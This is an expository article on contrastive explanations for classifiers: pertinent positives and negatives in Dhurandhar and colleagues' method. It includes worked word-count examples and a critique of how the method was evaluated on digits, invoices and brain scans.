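# Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives in text classification: what it means for a word to be necessary or absent

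## Text classifiers and the four ways a word can matter

A contrastive explanation gives the reasons a classifier chose one class rather than another. For a text classifier, those reasons include both words that the text contains and words that it does not. A film review might be classed as favourable because it contains "great" and does not contain "boring". In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) developed a general method for producing such explanations. A pertinent positive is a smallest part of the input that, taken alone, still gets the original class. A pertinent negative is a smallest addition to the input that changes the class, so the original class depends on its absence. They tested the method on handwritten digits, purchase invoices and brain scans. The method is harder to apply to text, because a word is either present or absent, while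 a pixel's brightness can change gradually, and because almost every word in the language is absent from any given text.

### What a text classifier does

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam" or "English" and "Finnish". Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work mainly with sentiment analysis, which means telling whether a writer likes or dislikes a film, a restaurant or a product. Their classifier, logistic regression, learns from texts that people have labelled. Training gives each feature of a text a weight, which is positive if the feature is evidence for the favourable class and negative if it is evidence against it. To classify a new text, the program multiplies each feature's value by its weight, then adds up the results and a fixed number called the bias.

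In their worked example, a short film review contains three words from a list of positive words (weight 2.5 each) and two from a list of negative words (weight −5.0 each). Four other features and a bias of 0.1 bring the total to 0.833. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns a total z into a probability, here 0.70. The probability is above one half exactly when z is above zero, so the sign of the total determines the class.

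A text classifier can use words as its features. A bag-of-words represents a text by how often each vocabulary word occurs, ignoring order. "I loved the film but not the book" and "I loved the book but not the film" have the same bag, so a classifier that uses only word counts must put them in the same class. A vocabulary usually has 10,000 to 50,000 words, so a short review has a count of zero for nearly all of them.

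The other common input is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word, placed so that words used in similar ways lie close together. *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains the idea with "ongchoi", a word few English readers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, and who has seen spinach and chard in similar sentences, will guess that it is a leafy green. Algorithms learn embeddings from the same kind of pattern in a large body of text, so "sweet" ends up near "honey" and "candy". A classifier built on embeddings can therefore treat "superb" much like other words of praise even if "superb" never appeared in the classifier's training texts, which a classifier built on counts cannot do. But embeddings make it harder to ask about missing words, because they have no equivalent of the explicit zero that a bag-of-words has for every word that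 does not occur.

### Why this rather than that?

The contrastive question predates text classifiers. *Making a Difference*, by the philosopher Peter Lipton, starts from the fact that people want different explanations of the same event. A peasant in India may attribute a famine there to drought, while a World Health Organization official may attribute it to the government's failure to store food. Lipton suggests that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why there was one in India rather than in other countries.

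On his account, a good answer cites a cause that made the difference, typically something present in the case that happened with no counterpart in the comparison case. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of the disease, if Jones did not have syphilis. If Jones had it too, the syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it does not answer the question.

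Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, applied these ideas to computing, drawing on a survey of more than 250 publications about how people explain things. He follows Lipton in calling what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. With a classifier, the foil is the contrast class, which is the class the input would have received instead. One of Miller's running examples is a program that labels pictures of arthropods. Six legs explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", but not why it chose "beetle" rather than "fly", since flies also have six legs. The second explanation has to mention another feature, such as the number of eyes.

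People often leave the foil unsaid. The foil in "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might be leaving it closed, opening the window, or letting Michael open the door. Miller regards inferring which one the questioner means as a real obstacle for explanation software. Sentiment analysis with two classes avoids the problem because there is only one alternative.

A different difficulty does carry over to text, which is deciding which absences matter. In Lipton's example, his fellow philosopher David Lewis goes to Monash University rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him and Oxford did not. Cambridge did not invite him either, but that absence is irrelevant. Lipton thought it was usually clear in practice which absence matters, and he left open what a principled test would be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a review containing six different words lacks 9,994, and it is far from clear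 at a glance which of those absences matter.

A classifier is easier to explain than a famine in one respect, because we can compare a case with itself. Lipton argued that this is the experiment we would ideally perform, comparing Smith with paresis to the same Smith without it. Nobody can observe both, so people compare Smith with someone else, Jones. With a classifier, anyone can change a word in the text, run the program again and see which class it returns.

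### The medical origin, and a difference that matters for text

Dhurandhar and colleagues took the terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" from medicine and criminology. Their medical example is a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum (matter coughed up from the airways) or chills. The cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia. The absence of sputum and chills leads the doctor to diagnose flu, so sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives.

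Doctors note only some of the symptoms a patient lacks. *The chief complaint driven medical history* (Nierenberg, 2017) describes how experienced emergency physicians form several candidate diagnoses almost immediately and then look for findings that support or count against each. For pain in the upper middle of the abdomen, they ask early about alcohol, a frequent cause of pancreatitis, and about shortness of breath, because pain there can come from the heart. A missing symptom is pertinent because a rival diagnosis would have led the doctor to expect it, so the medical notion already involves a contrast between diagnoses.

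In medicine, a pertinent negative is a finding that the doctor records as absent. AAPC, an American association for medical coders, advises its readers on what to do when a note "contains a pertinent negative", such as a statement that the patient has no fever. A request filed with HL7, a body that sets standards for exchanging health data, gives "No glaucoma" and "No vision loss" as pertinent negatives for a patient whose diabetes has damaged the retina. When the 2018 method of Dhurandhar and colleagues is applied to text, a pertinent negative is a word that does not occur at all. This difference is harmless for pictures but awkward for text, because a note that reads "no sputum" contains the word "sputum".

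Software makes errors when it treats a negated word as if it were asserted. *A Novel Technique to Identify Intimate Partner Violence in a Hospital Setting* describes a search of hospital records that counted visits by patients who had denied any partner violence as cases of it, because the notes contained the words. To prevent this, the researchers tagged every word between a negation word such as "denies" and the end of the phrase, so that "violence" became "violence_neg", in effect a different word. A short list of negation words can be enough to catch most negations. *A controlled trial of automated classification of negation from clinical notes* cites an earlier study in which "no", "not", "denied" or "denies", and "without" made up 92.5% of the negations.

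An unmentioned finding is also weaker evidence than a stated negative. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* distinguishes a "strong no", where strong information supports the label "disease absent", from a "weak no", where the supporting information is weak. A record may lack a disease code only because no doctor looked for the disease. According to *What is important to the GP in recognizing acute appendicitis in children*, doctors also tend to record what they find more often than what they rule out. A doctor's pertinent negative is close to a strong no because someone checked and the answer was no. When "boring" is absent from a film review, the reviewer may have considered the word and rejected it, but more likely it never came up.

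### A classifier small enough to check by hand

One example is a classifier that works from word counts, with a bias of −0.5 and the weights in the following table. Every other word has a weight of 0.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| great | 2.0 |
| wonderful | 1.3 |
| slow | −1.0 |
| not | −1.2 |
| dull | −1.5 |
| boring | −2.5 |
| awful | −3.5 |

A text is positive if its score is above 0 and negative otherwise. (In "pertinent positive", "positive" means that something is present, not that the text expresses praise.) An empty text scores −0.5, so the default class, which the classifier gives to an empty or uninformative text, is negative.

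The review is "Great cast, wonderful score, slow plot", where "score" means the film's music and carries no weight. The classifier computes −0.5 + 2.0 + 1.3 − 1.0 = 1.8, which is positive. Keeping one of the review's words and removing the rest gives quite a different explanation of this result from removing only one word.

| Word in the review | Score of the word alone | Score of the review without the word |
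|---|---|---|
| great | 1.5, positive | −0.2, negative |
| wonderful | 0.8, positive | 0.5, positive |
| slow | −1.5, negative | 2.8, positive |
| cast, score or plot | −0.5, negative | 1.8, positive |

Two words in the review, "great" and "wonderful", are each enough on their own to get the positive class. Each is a complete pertinent positive, because nothing smaller than one word gets that class. The definition gives no reason to prefer either. Which one a program reports depends on how its search measures size, and a search that favours the higher score would pick "great".

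Of the words present, only "great" is necessary. Deleting it lowers the review's score to −0.2 and changes its class, while deleting "wonderful" lowers the score to 0.5 and leaves the review positive. Deletion is the simplest way to remove a word, and other ways can give different answers.

"Slow" is neither sufficient nor necessary for the positive class, but it takes a full point off the score. Many explanation methods produce attributions, which are scores for how much each word present pushed the classifier towards a class. An attribution would mark "slow" as evidence for the negative class. Dhurandhar and colleagues insist that such a feature is not a pertinent negative. "Slow" is in the text and counts against the verdict, whereas a pertinent negative is missing from the text and its absence supports the verdict. They believe, though they do not present it as a finding, that a person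 who asks why the review is positive mainly wants the supporting evidence.

Adding a single word flips the class if it lowers the score by at least 1.8. "Boring" brings the score to −0.7 and "awful" brings it to −1.7, so each is a pertinent negative, and the positive classification depends on both words being absent.

Adding "dull" to the review gives a score of 0.3, and adding "not" gives 0.6, so neither word flips the class on its own, even though "dull" is plainly a word of complaint. Adding both gives −0.9, which does flip the class. Whether the pair counts as a pertinent negative depends on what "smallest" means. The pair is smallest in the sense that both words are needed for the flip, but not in word count, since "boring" flips the class alone.

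The classifier handles it badly when a reviewer states an absence the way a doctor does. Adding "boring" to the review brings the score to −0.7. Adding "not boring", which any reader takes as mild praise, brings it down further, to −1.9. This happens because "not" has its own negative weight and the bag-of-words doesn't record which word it negates.

### Sufficient and necessary are different properties

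"Wonderful" is sufficient for the positive class but not necessary. A word can also be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose the bias were −1.6 instead of −0.5. The review would score 0.7 and still be positive. "Great" alone would score 0.4, which makes it a pertinent positive, while "wonderful" alone would score −0.3, too low for the positive class. Yet deleting "wonderful" from the review would lower its score to −0.6, so "wonderful" would be necessary. The pertinent positive "great" would be correct but would leave out a word that the decision depends on.

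A pertinent positive therefore guarantees that its words are sufficient for the classification, but not that they are necessary. They are sufficient on their own, and adding other words can change the result. "Great" alone gives the positive class, but "Great cast, awful plot" scores −2.0. Similarly, in the flu example, cough, cold and fever also fit pneumonia, so they indicate flu only if sputum and chills are absent.

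Pertinent negatives, by contrast, are guaranteed to be necessary but not to be sufficient. The absence of "boring" is necessary for the review to be classified as positive, but it is not sufficient for a text in general to be classified as positive. An empty text also lacks "boring", and it is classified as negative.

The distinction matters because people seem to want both properties from an explanation. Miller reports an example from Lipton about a beetle whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations. Neither mutation is necessary, because the other would have the same effect. The temperature is necessary, and Lipton held that we prefer to cite it. The philosopher James Woodward argued that people also favour a cause that is sufficient to produce its effect without any other. In the review, "great" is both necessary and sufficient, while "wonderful"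 is only sufficient. Someone given "wonderful" as the explanation would be wrong to infer that the review would have been classified differently without that word.

The literature on the method can lead readers to make this mistake. Dhurandhar and colleagues define a pertinent positive as "minimally sufficient", but when discussing their digit images they describe it as "necessary and sufficient" for the class. Their definition supports only the claim of sufficiency.

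Some later descriptions depart further from the original definitions. The Alan Turing Institute's *Contrastive Explanation Method*, a reference page for practitioners, defines pertinent negatives as minimal features "that could be removed to change the prediction". This reverses the original definition, in which a pertinent negative is something to add. Under the page's wording, "great" would be a pertinent negative of the review, and "boring" could not be one. The page defines pertinent positives as features that must be present to maintain the prediction, so both definitions describe necessary features and pick out much the same ones. Its example of a rejected loan application treats an extra £5,000 of annual income as a pertinent positive. In the original sense, the extra income is a pertinent negative because it is absent and adding it would turn the rejection into an approval. Another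 short reference entry, *Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM)*, keeps to the original direction, describing pertinent negatives as features that should be absent if the decision is to stand.

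## The contrastive explanation method and its two searches

Dhurandhar and colleagues propose that an explanation of a classifier's output should list both what is present in the input and what is absent, as descriptions of people sometimes do. In their example, Steve is the tall man with long hair who does not wear glasses. Bob is also tall with long hair, but he wears glasses, so a description of only Steve's height and hair would fit both men. Similarly, the explanation lists only the few absences that separate the input from the nearest other class.

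An explanation that covers only the words present in a text can miss differences between classifiers. For example, the word-count classifier described earlier gives "Great cast, wonderful score, slow plot" a score of 1.8. A second classifier might have the same weights, except that its weight for "boring" is 0. Each word in the review contributes the same amount to both scores, so the lists of contributions are identical. But adding "boring" to the review changes its class only under the first classifier.

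One of the paper's pictures, a handwritten 4, has both a pertinent negative and a feature that counts against the class, as "slow" does in the review. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that works backwards through a neural network and divides its output score among the pixels, marks a small curve at the upper left as evidence against "4". The pertinent negative is a missing horizontal line that would turn the 4 into a 9 if it were added. Labelling both "negative" would obscure the fact that the curve is a reason to doubt the classification, while the line's absence is a reason to be confident in it.

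Using absent features to support a class was a less new idea than Dhurandhar and colleagues believed. In the published conference reviews of their 2018 paper, one reviewer named two earlier works that had already done this. The paper added a search that produces a definite addition and confirms that it changes the class. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to be most useful between classes that resemble each other, such as flu and pneumonia. Between a microwave and an airplane, they expect so many pertinent negatives that the list would probably overwhelm the reader.

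### The two optimisation problems

The method turns each half of the explanation into a minimisation problem. Let x₀ be the input, s(x) the score that the classifier gives an input x for the original class, and r(x) the highest score that it gives x for any other class. The unknown is δ (delta), a set of numbers with one entry for each feature. In the search for a pertinent negative, δ is what the program adds to the input, and the program looks for the δ that minimises

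c · max{ s(x₀ + δ) − r(x₀ + δ), −κ } + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

In the search for a pertinent positive, δ is what the program keeps of the input, and the classifier receives δ alone:

c · max{ r(δ) − s(δ), −κ } + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

The part in curly brackets is a hinge loss, a penalty that falls steadily until a condition holds and then stays flat. For a pertinent negative, it equals the original class's lead over its best rival until the rival is ahead by κ (kappa), the confidence margin, and then stays at −κ. In the film review example, the lead is the score, which is −0.7 after adding "boring" and −1.7 after adding "awful". If κ is 0, the loss is 0 for both words, so they count as equally successful. If κ is 1, the loss is −0.7 for "boring" and −1 for "awful", so the stronger word has the lower loss. For a pertinent positive, the two scores swap places, and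 the original class has to score higher than its best rival.

Because r is the highest score among all the other classes, the program itself determines the contrast class. The rival class that is easiest to reach becomes the "that" in "why this rather than that?".

The next two terms measure the size of δ. The L1 penalty, ‖δ‖₁, adds up the absolute values of its entries, and the squared L2 penalty, ‖δ‖₂², adds up their squares. The L1 penalty grows at the same rate however small the change, which pushes unimportant entries to exactly zero. The squared L2 penalty weighs most heavily on large individual changes. With the L1 term multiplied by β = 0.1, the paper's setting, brightening one pixel by a full unit gives a total penalty of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, while brightening ten pixels by a tenth each gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The "smallest" addition is the one with the lowest combined penalty, so it can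 be ten faint pixels rather than one bright one. Faint pixels are harmless in a picture, but the same penalties applied to word counts yield fractions of words.

The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a neural network that compresses an input and then rebuilds an approximation of it. An autoencoder trained on real digits rebuilds digits well and scribbles badly, so its error roughly measures how unrealistic an image is. The constant γ (gamma) sets the weight of this error, and setting γ to 0 removes the term.

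The first search is also limited to adding features, and the second to keeping features the input already has. Without this limit, the first search would be an ordinary adversarial attack, which looks for a small change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer.

### Why absence is easy to define for digits

The direction rule needs a value that represents absence. The paper uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits drawn in white on a black background, where background pixels have the value zero. Raising a pixel above zero adds part of a stroke, and lowering it to zero removes that part. Zero is therefore a natural "absent" value for every pixel, and the program can approach it gradually. This treats black as a lack of information, even though the dark hole in a 0 helps identify the digit.

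Other data rarely come with such a value. A reviewer asked how the paper's set notation, which treats features as being "in" the input, applies to continuous quantities. Seldon, a company that publishes a free implementation, uses a workable rule in its *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem*. The user supplies a "no information" value for each feature. A change counts as an addition if it moves the feature farther from that value and as a removal if it moves the feature closer. If the user has no such value, the program can use each feature's median or mean from the training data. Seldon warns in its manual, *CEM*, that these values are often hard to find and depend on knowledge of the subject.

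Some of the original team came to see the zero as a weakness. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, call it a "strong implicit assumption" and replace it with a "base value" for each feature. Ideally the user chooses these values; otherwise the program uses the median of a numerical feature and the most common value of a categorical one. The paper also points out that a classifier may assign a blank image to some class with high confidence. If that class is "1", and κ and γ are 0, the 2018 objective would give every picture of a 1 an empty pertinent positive, because the blank image satisfies the class condition and no image is smaller.

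### How the solver works

The solver is a projected version of FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which suits problems with an L1 penalty. In the search for a pertinent negative, δ starts at zero for every pixel. Each iteration computes how fast the objective, excluding its L1 term, would change if each pixel changed slightly, then moves δ a short step in the direction that lowers it.

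The program applies the L1 penalty by moving every entry of δ towards zero by β, and any entry whose magnitude is at most β becomes zero. With β at 0.1, an entry of 0.35 becomes 0.25, an entry of −0.35 becomes −0.25, and an entry of 0.08 becomes zero. A projection step then enforces the direction rule. The entry of −0.25 would remove some of the stroke, which this search does not permit, so the program resets it to zero. Finally, the program moves δ further in the direction of its last change, by a fraction k/(k + 3) of that change, where k is the iteration number. This momentum therefore increases as the search goes on.

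After 1,000 iterations, the program keeps the δ with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² among those that met the class condition. The autoencoder's error influences the search but not this final choice, so the selected δ may not be the most realistic of the valid candidates.

The constant c, which sets the weight of the class condition against everything else, is harder to set. The paper starts it at 0.1 and uses a step size of 0.01. If γ is 0, a pixel moves away from zero in the first iteration only if 0.01 × c × slope is greater than 0.1, where the slope is the rate at which brightening the pixel reduces the original class's lead. At c = 0.1, the slope would have to be more than 100. If no pixel passes that threshold, the next iteration starts from the same place with a smaller step, so the round ends with every pixel still at zero.

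Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore run nine rounds of 1,000 iterations. After a round that finds no valid δ, the program multiplies c by ten. After a successful round, it lowers c to give the size penalties more influence. Seldon's code does this by moving c halfway back to the last value that failed, so if 1 fails and 10 succeeds, the next round uses 5.5. The explanation is the smallest valid δ from all the rounds.

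This search for c takes up much of the running time. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, timed a closely related method on MNIST. Without an autoencoder, it took about 13 seconds and 5,158 steps per digit, with most of the time spent finding a usable range for c. If c was too small, the L1 penalty cancelled every change, and if it was too large, the changes spread over many pixels.

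A conference reviewer complained that the main paper did not discuss how to choose c, β and γ, and that the supplement described only the procedure. The choice matters when the data is not simple. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) describes an attempt to explain an Atari-playing program's moves with pertinent negatives. After an extensive search over settings, the method produced screens that were either identical to the original or covered in "snow".

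### Digits, invoices and brain scans

None of the three datasets that Dhurandhar and colleagues used contains text. The MNIST classifier was right on 99.4% of test digits. Its pertinent negatives are easy to follow. A short bar at the top turns a 3 into a 5, a loop turns a 1 into a 6, and extra strokes turn a 0 into an 8. The pertinent positives are harder to interpret. Without the autoencoder, a small part of the tail of a 2 was enough for the classifier to return "2", while the search with the autoencoder kept a much thicker tail and more of the curve. The pertinent positives found with the autoencoder generally included all the pixels found without it, plus others.

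They considered the autoencoder versions "visually more interpretable". A reviewer called this subjective and asked for a measurement across several people. Van Looveren and Klaise later supplied a measurement, but it was automated and covered a search that could remove pixels as well as add them. They trained one autoencoder only on digits of the new class and another only on digits of the original class, then divided the first one's reconstruction error on the altered digit by the second one's. A ratio above 1 means that the altered digit still looks more like the original class. Across 1,500 altered digits for each version, the autoencoder term lowered the average ratio from 1.56 to 1.36, and a second measure hardly changed. They describe the altered digits from both versions as "sparse but uninterpretable". The term rewards resemblance to digits in general, so a 5 with a few stray pixels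 can score well because it still looks like a 5, even if the classifier now returns "3".

The invoice experiment is the closest of the three to text, because its features are events that either occur or do not. One reviewer described the data as text-based, although the network received coded facts about each invoice and not its wording. The data covered a year of invoices sent to a large corporation by vendors in 150 countries. A team of approvers had labelled the invoices as low, medium or high risk, and a small neural network reproduced these labels with 91.6% accuracy. The paper gives one example from each class.

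| Risk | What the invoice showed | Pertinent positive | Pertinent negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | unusually high spending, registered vendor, business ID number | registered vendor, business ID number | high-risk country |
| Medium | registered vendor, risky commodity, high-risk country | registered vendor, risky commodity | vendor on a forbidden-parties list |
| High | unusually high spending, risky commodity, low financial maturity, PO box as the only address | unusually high spending, risky commodity, PO box as the only address | registered vendor, business ID number |

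In the medium-risk invoice example, the program chose the contrast class. The invoice could have moved to low or high risk, and high was nearer, so the pertinent negative explains why the invoice is not high risk. It does not help a vendor who wants to know why the invoice is not low risk. Replacing r in the objective with the score of a specific class would let the person asking choose the contrast class.

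Experts then examined 45 invoices, 15 from each class, and judged whether the highlighted features were suitable to produce the classification. They accepted the pertinent positives for 90.3% of invoices and the pertinent negatives for 94.7%. For comparison, they also judged the features that two attribution methods marked as supporting the class. They accepted those from LRP for 88.2% of invoices and those from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single input, for 86.6%. Neither method produced anything comparable to a pertinent negative.

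These differences are tiny. Pertinent positives and LRP are 2.1 percentage points apart, less than one invoice out of 45. Also, 90.3% of 45 is 40.6 invoices, and the paper does not explain the fraction. A reviewer doubted that the differences were statistically significant, remarked that the experts seemed to like everything the algorithm produced, and wondered whether people are good at judging invoice risk at all. A deeper problem is that the experts judged whether the reasons were sensible, and a network can have bad reasons. If it had relied on a silly feature, an accurate explanation would have named that feature and the experts would have rejected the explanation. The 94.7% for pertinent negatives is encouraging, but there is no rival method's score to compare it with.

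For the brain scans, the classifier had to tell autistic people from others by how strongly activity in 200 brain regions rose and fell together. The data came from 147 autistic and 146 other subjects. The analysis covered ten subjects, five from each predicted class. In four of the five classified as autistic, the pertinent positives lay mostly in the visual network, and in all five the pertinent negatives tended to involve the default mode network, a set of regions most active at rest. The pattern was reversed in the other five. LRP identified the visual network in only two of the five classified as autistic.

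The authors interpret this as agreeing with earlier findings about autism and suggest that the method could help reduce diagnostic errors. The evidence is too weak to support that. Their network was right about 61% of the time on two groups of nearly equal size, where guessing would be right about half the time. An explanation of such a network shows how a poor classifier makes its decisions, and the evidence for the method's advantage over LRP comes from two people.

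### What the 100% success rate measures

Dhurandhar and colleagues also ran a numerical check on all three datasets. The classifier always predicted the original class when they gave it a pertinent positive by itself, and always predicted a different class when they added the pertinent negative to the original input. They conclude from this that the method "can be trusted" to produce informative explanations.

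But the solver accepts a δ only if the classifier returns the required class, so running the classifier on that δ again repeats the acceptance test. Anything below 100% would point to a bug or to an input for which the search had found no answer. The 100% figure does show that the search succeeded on these inputs, which is useful because the search can fail, as the unchanged Atari screens show. In a later benchmark on tabular data, in *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic CounterFactuals (ONB-MACF)* (2024), the method also has a success rate of 1.000 on all five datasets.

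A method can also achieve a perfect rate with useless explanations. If it returned the entire original image as the pertinent positive, the classifier would predict the original class every time. The check therefore cannot show that a pertinent positive is small, that an addition looks real, or that either one helps a reader. After reading the authors' reply, one reviewer still wanted numerical evidence about the quality of the features the method selects.

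### Whether pertinent positives are necessary

The paper calls the digit explanations "necessary and sufficient", but its pertinent-positive objective enforces only sufficiency. The objective uses the classifier's scores only on the kept part, as r(δ) and s(δ). Testing necessity would require removing the kept part and running the classifier on the remainder, x₀ − δ, and no term in the objective does this. The search can therefore return a stroke that is sufficient but not necessary, like "wonderful" in the review.

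The objective does come close to a weaker kind of necessity. If the solver finds the true minimum with κ and γ at 0, every pixel in the pertinent positive is needed for the pertinent positive to keep its class. If the class survived blanking one of them, the smaller set would have been a better solution because its size penalty is lower. This doesn't establish whether the class would survive blanking the same pixel in the full image. A step-by-step search through a neural network also cannot guarantee finding the true minimum.

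With the autoencoder, even the weaker claim fails, as the paper's own results show. The larger pertinent positives contain the smaller ones, which are already enough to produce the class, so the classifier doesn't need the extra pixels. They only make the digit look better. This problem doesn't arise for pertinent negatives, because their objective is evaluated on the full input plus the addition.

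The stronger reading still appears in teaching material. IBM's tutorial for a later version of the method, AIX360's *CEM MAF CelebA*, defines a pertinent positive as a minimal set of features such that the class would change if any one of them were missing from the sample. The tutorial's program does not test this. It ranks patches of a photograph by importance and adds them one at a time until the classifier returns the original class, which happens at the sixth patch. It never removes a patch from the selected set or from the full photograph.

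### Adding concepts instead of pixels

That later version deals with colour photographs, where the black background no longer helps. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) observe that brightening an object's pixels against a pale background can make the object vanish, even though the change would count as an addition. They redefine addition as introducing a concept, such as makeup or a fringe, without removing any existing one.

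For photographs of celebrities, the method uses 11 small networks trained to score attributes such as grey hair, lipstick and high cheekbones. An image generator then proposes altered faces. The objective keeps the hinge loss from 2018 and adds a penalty whenever an attribute's score falls below its value in the original face. Other terms favour adding few attributes and staying close to the original face. The classifier sorts faces by age, sex and whether the person is smiling, and a typical explanation is that a face is classified as not smiling because it lacks high cheekbones. The same approach works on skin lesions. In one example, a lesion is classified as a melanoma rather than an ordinary mole because it is not rounder.

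This also softened the rule against removal, because the projection step used in 2018 made a forbidden change impossible, whereas a penalty only discourages it. In one example, the program turned a woman's face into a man's partly by removing her fringe, which Luss and colleagues acknowledge breaks their constraint. The explanations also depend on the accuracy of the attribute networks. "Oval face" appears in several published examples, but the network that detects it was right on only 63.7% of test images.

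They also asked 200 information technology workers, recruited online, to rate how useful different explanations were. Pertinent negatives scored slightly higher than the others, and pertinent positives scored about the same as Grad-CAM, a method that colours the influential regions of an image. The comparison was not quite even, because the pertinent negatives came with a written statement of what would have to change, while participants had to interpret the other methods' pictures themselves.

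## Applying the method to word counts and word vectors

El Zini and Awad (2022) note in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, a study of contrastive explanations for text, that Dhurandhar and colleagues "did not apply their pertinent negatives to natural language data". But the film-review classifier is small enough that we can work out by hand what the method would return.

Zero is as natural an "absent" value for word counts as it is for the pixels of a digit, so both direction rules carry over unchanged. Fractional values are a problem, though, because a text cannot contain 0.3 of the word "awful" the way a pixel can be 30% bright. The classifier's formula still multiplies the 0.3 by −3.5, which lowers the score by 1.05.

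### Fractions of words

"Great cast, wonderful score, slow plot" scores 1.8. With the paper's settings, the first two rounds of the search for a pertinent negative add no words, because even the increase in "awful" is too small to remain after the L1 penalty. In the third round, with c at 10, the first step raises "awful" to 0.35, "boring" to 0.25, "dull" to 0.15 and "not" to 0.12. The penalty then subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving a quarter of "awful" and smaller fractions of the other three words. The score is now about 0.45, and the next step makes it negative.

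The addition with the smallest penalty has an exact formula if the program may add only words that the review lacks, there is no autoencoder or margin (κ = 0), and the score only has to reach the boundary at zero. If one copy of a word lowers the score by a, the best amount of that word to add is (λa − β)/2, or zero where that is negative. The number λ is the same for every word and is set so that the additions lower the score by 1.8 in total. With β at 0.1, λ is about 0.20.

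| Word | Weight | Amount added | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful | −3.5 | 0.30 | −1.06 |
| boring | −2.5 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| dull | −1.5 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| not | −1.2 | 0.07 | −0.09 |

Like ten faint pixels, this mixture has a much smaller size penalty than one complete word, about 0.22 against 1.1 for a whole "awful" or "boring". If the program could also increase the counts of words already in the review, it would add 0.05 of another "slow".

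Rounding these amounts to the nearest whole word gives zero for all four, so the review and its class stay the same. Rounding them all up adds four words and brings the score to −6.9, although adding only "boring" or "awful" would have been enough to change the class.

A larger β leaves fewer words in the answer, but their amounts are still fractional. Once β is above about 2.6, only "awful" remains, at 0.51. This rounds up to one whole word, which flips the class. But if the review had scored 1.7 instead of 1.8, the amount would have been 0.49 and rounding would have removed the word.

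The pertinent positive has the same problem. Its optimal solution keeps 0.18 of "great" and 0.10 of "wonderful", which together cancel the bias of −0.5. Rounding these counts to whole numbers leaves an empty text, which the classifier labels negative.

Both fractional answers would pass the numerical check in the 2018 paper if they were moved slightly past the boundary, but no one could write the text they describe.

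### Searching over whole words

The obvious remedy is to let the program add or keep only complete words, and to measure size by counting them. The solver can then no longer follow a slope, so in general it has to try combinations. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a review of six different words, a search for pertinent negatives has 9,994 single additions to test, which is manageable, but about 50 million pairs and 166 billion triples. Pertinent positives are easier to find because the candidates come only from the text. The six-word review has 64 subsets, and a review with 200 different words has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples.

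For a classifier that adds up weights, sorting is enough to find the smallest pertinent positive made of whole features, as Artelt and Hammer (2020) show in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*. The program ranks the features by how much each contributes to the original class, then keeps them from the top until the classifier predicts that class. In the review, "great" contributes 2.0, "wonderful" 1.3, the three neutral words 0 and "slow" −1.0. Keeping "great" gives a score of 1.5, so the program stops after one word. The method guarantees the smallest number of words, but other sets of the same size may also work. Here, "wonderful" alone would be enough.

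Sorting the absent words by how strongly they count against the class finds pertinent negatives in the same way. "Awful" comes first, and adding it changes the review's predicted class. This shortcut relies on each word contributing the same amount whatever else the text contains. It therefore also works for Gaussian naive Bayes, which scores each feature separately, but not for a neural network in which "not" changes the effect of "boring".

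Artelt and Hammer also offer a two-phase procedure that allows fractions and then repairs them. The first phase minimises the total amount kept while preserving the class, which leaves 0.25 of "great" in the review. The second phase holds every discarded feature at zero and moves the kept ones as close to their original values as possible without changing the class, which restores "great" to a full word.

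For word counts, each count must also stay between zero and its value in the text, a constraint the formulation allows but does not impose. Without it, the optimal solution to the first phase is a count of minus 0.14 for "awful", because subtracting a negative word raises the score just as adding a positive one does.

For logistic regression on four small datasets about irises, house prices, tumours and wines, Artelt and Hammer found that the two-phase procedure kept as few features as the exact method, and one feature was enough in every case. The second phase brought the kept value almost back to the original on three of the datasets. It made no difference on the tumour data, and they suspect unsuitable settings were the reason. They tested only datasets with at most 30 features, not text, where a classifier has thousands.

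They depart from the 2018 definition by treating a pertinent negative as the smallest change that produces another class, whether that change adds or removes features. For the review, deleting "great" is then as good an answer as adding "boring". This simplifies the calculation, but it no longer distinguishes a word that must be present ("great") from one that must be absent ("boring"), as the original definition did.

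*Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) presents a related method that marks whole phrases in a text as sufficient or necessary for a neural network's prediction. In one sentence, "not" was sufficient for the network to predict negative sentiment. The researchers then reworded the sentence to make its meaning positive. The network still classified three versions containing "not" as negative. It classified a version without "not" as positive, and "very realistic" was both sufficient and necessary for that prediction. Marking whole phrases made the fault easy to see, and the paper suggests fixing it by training on more sentences that use "not" in similar contexts. However, the method marks only phrases that are present in the text.

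### When an empty text already has the class

An empty text scores −0.5, so the example classifier returns "negative" unless the text contains enough praise. The smallest pertinent positive of every text in the negative class is therefore empty, just as it is for images classified as "1" when a blank image also gets that class.

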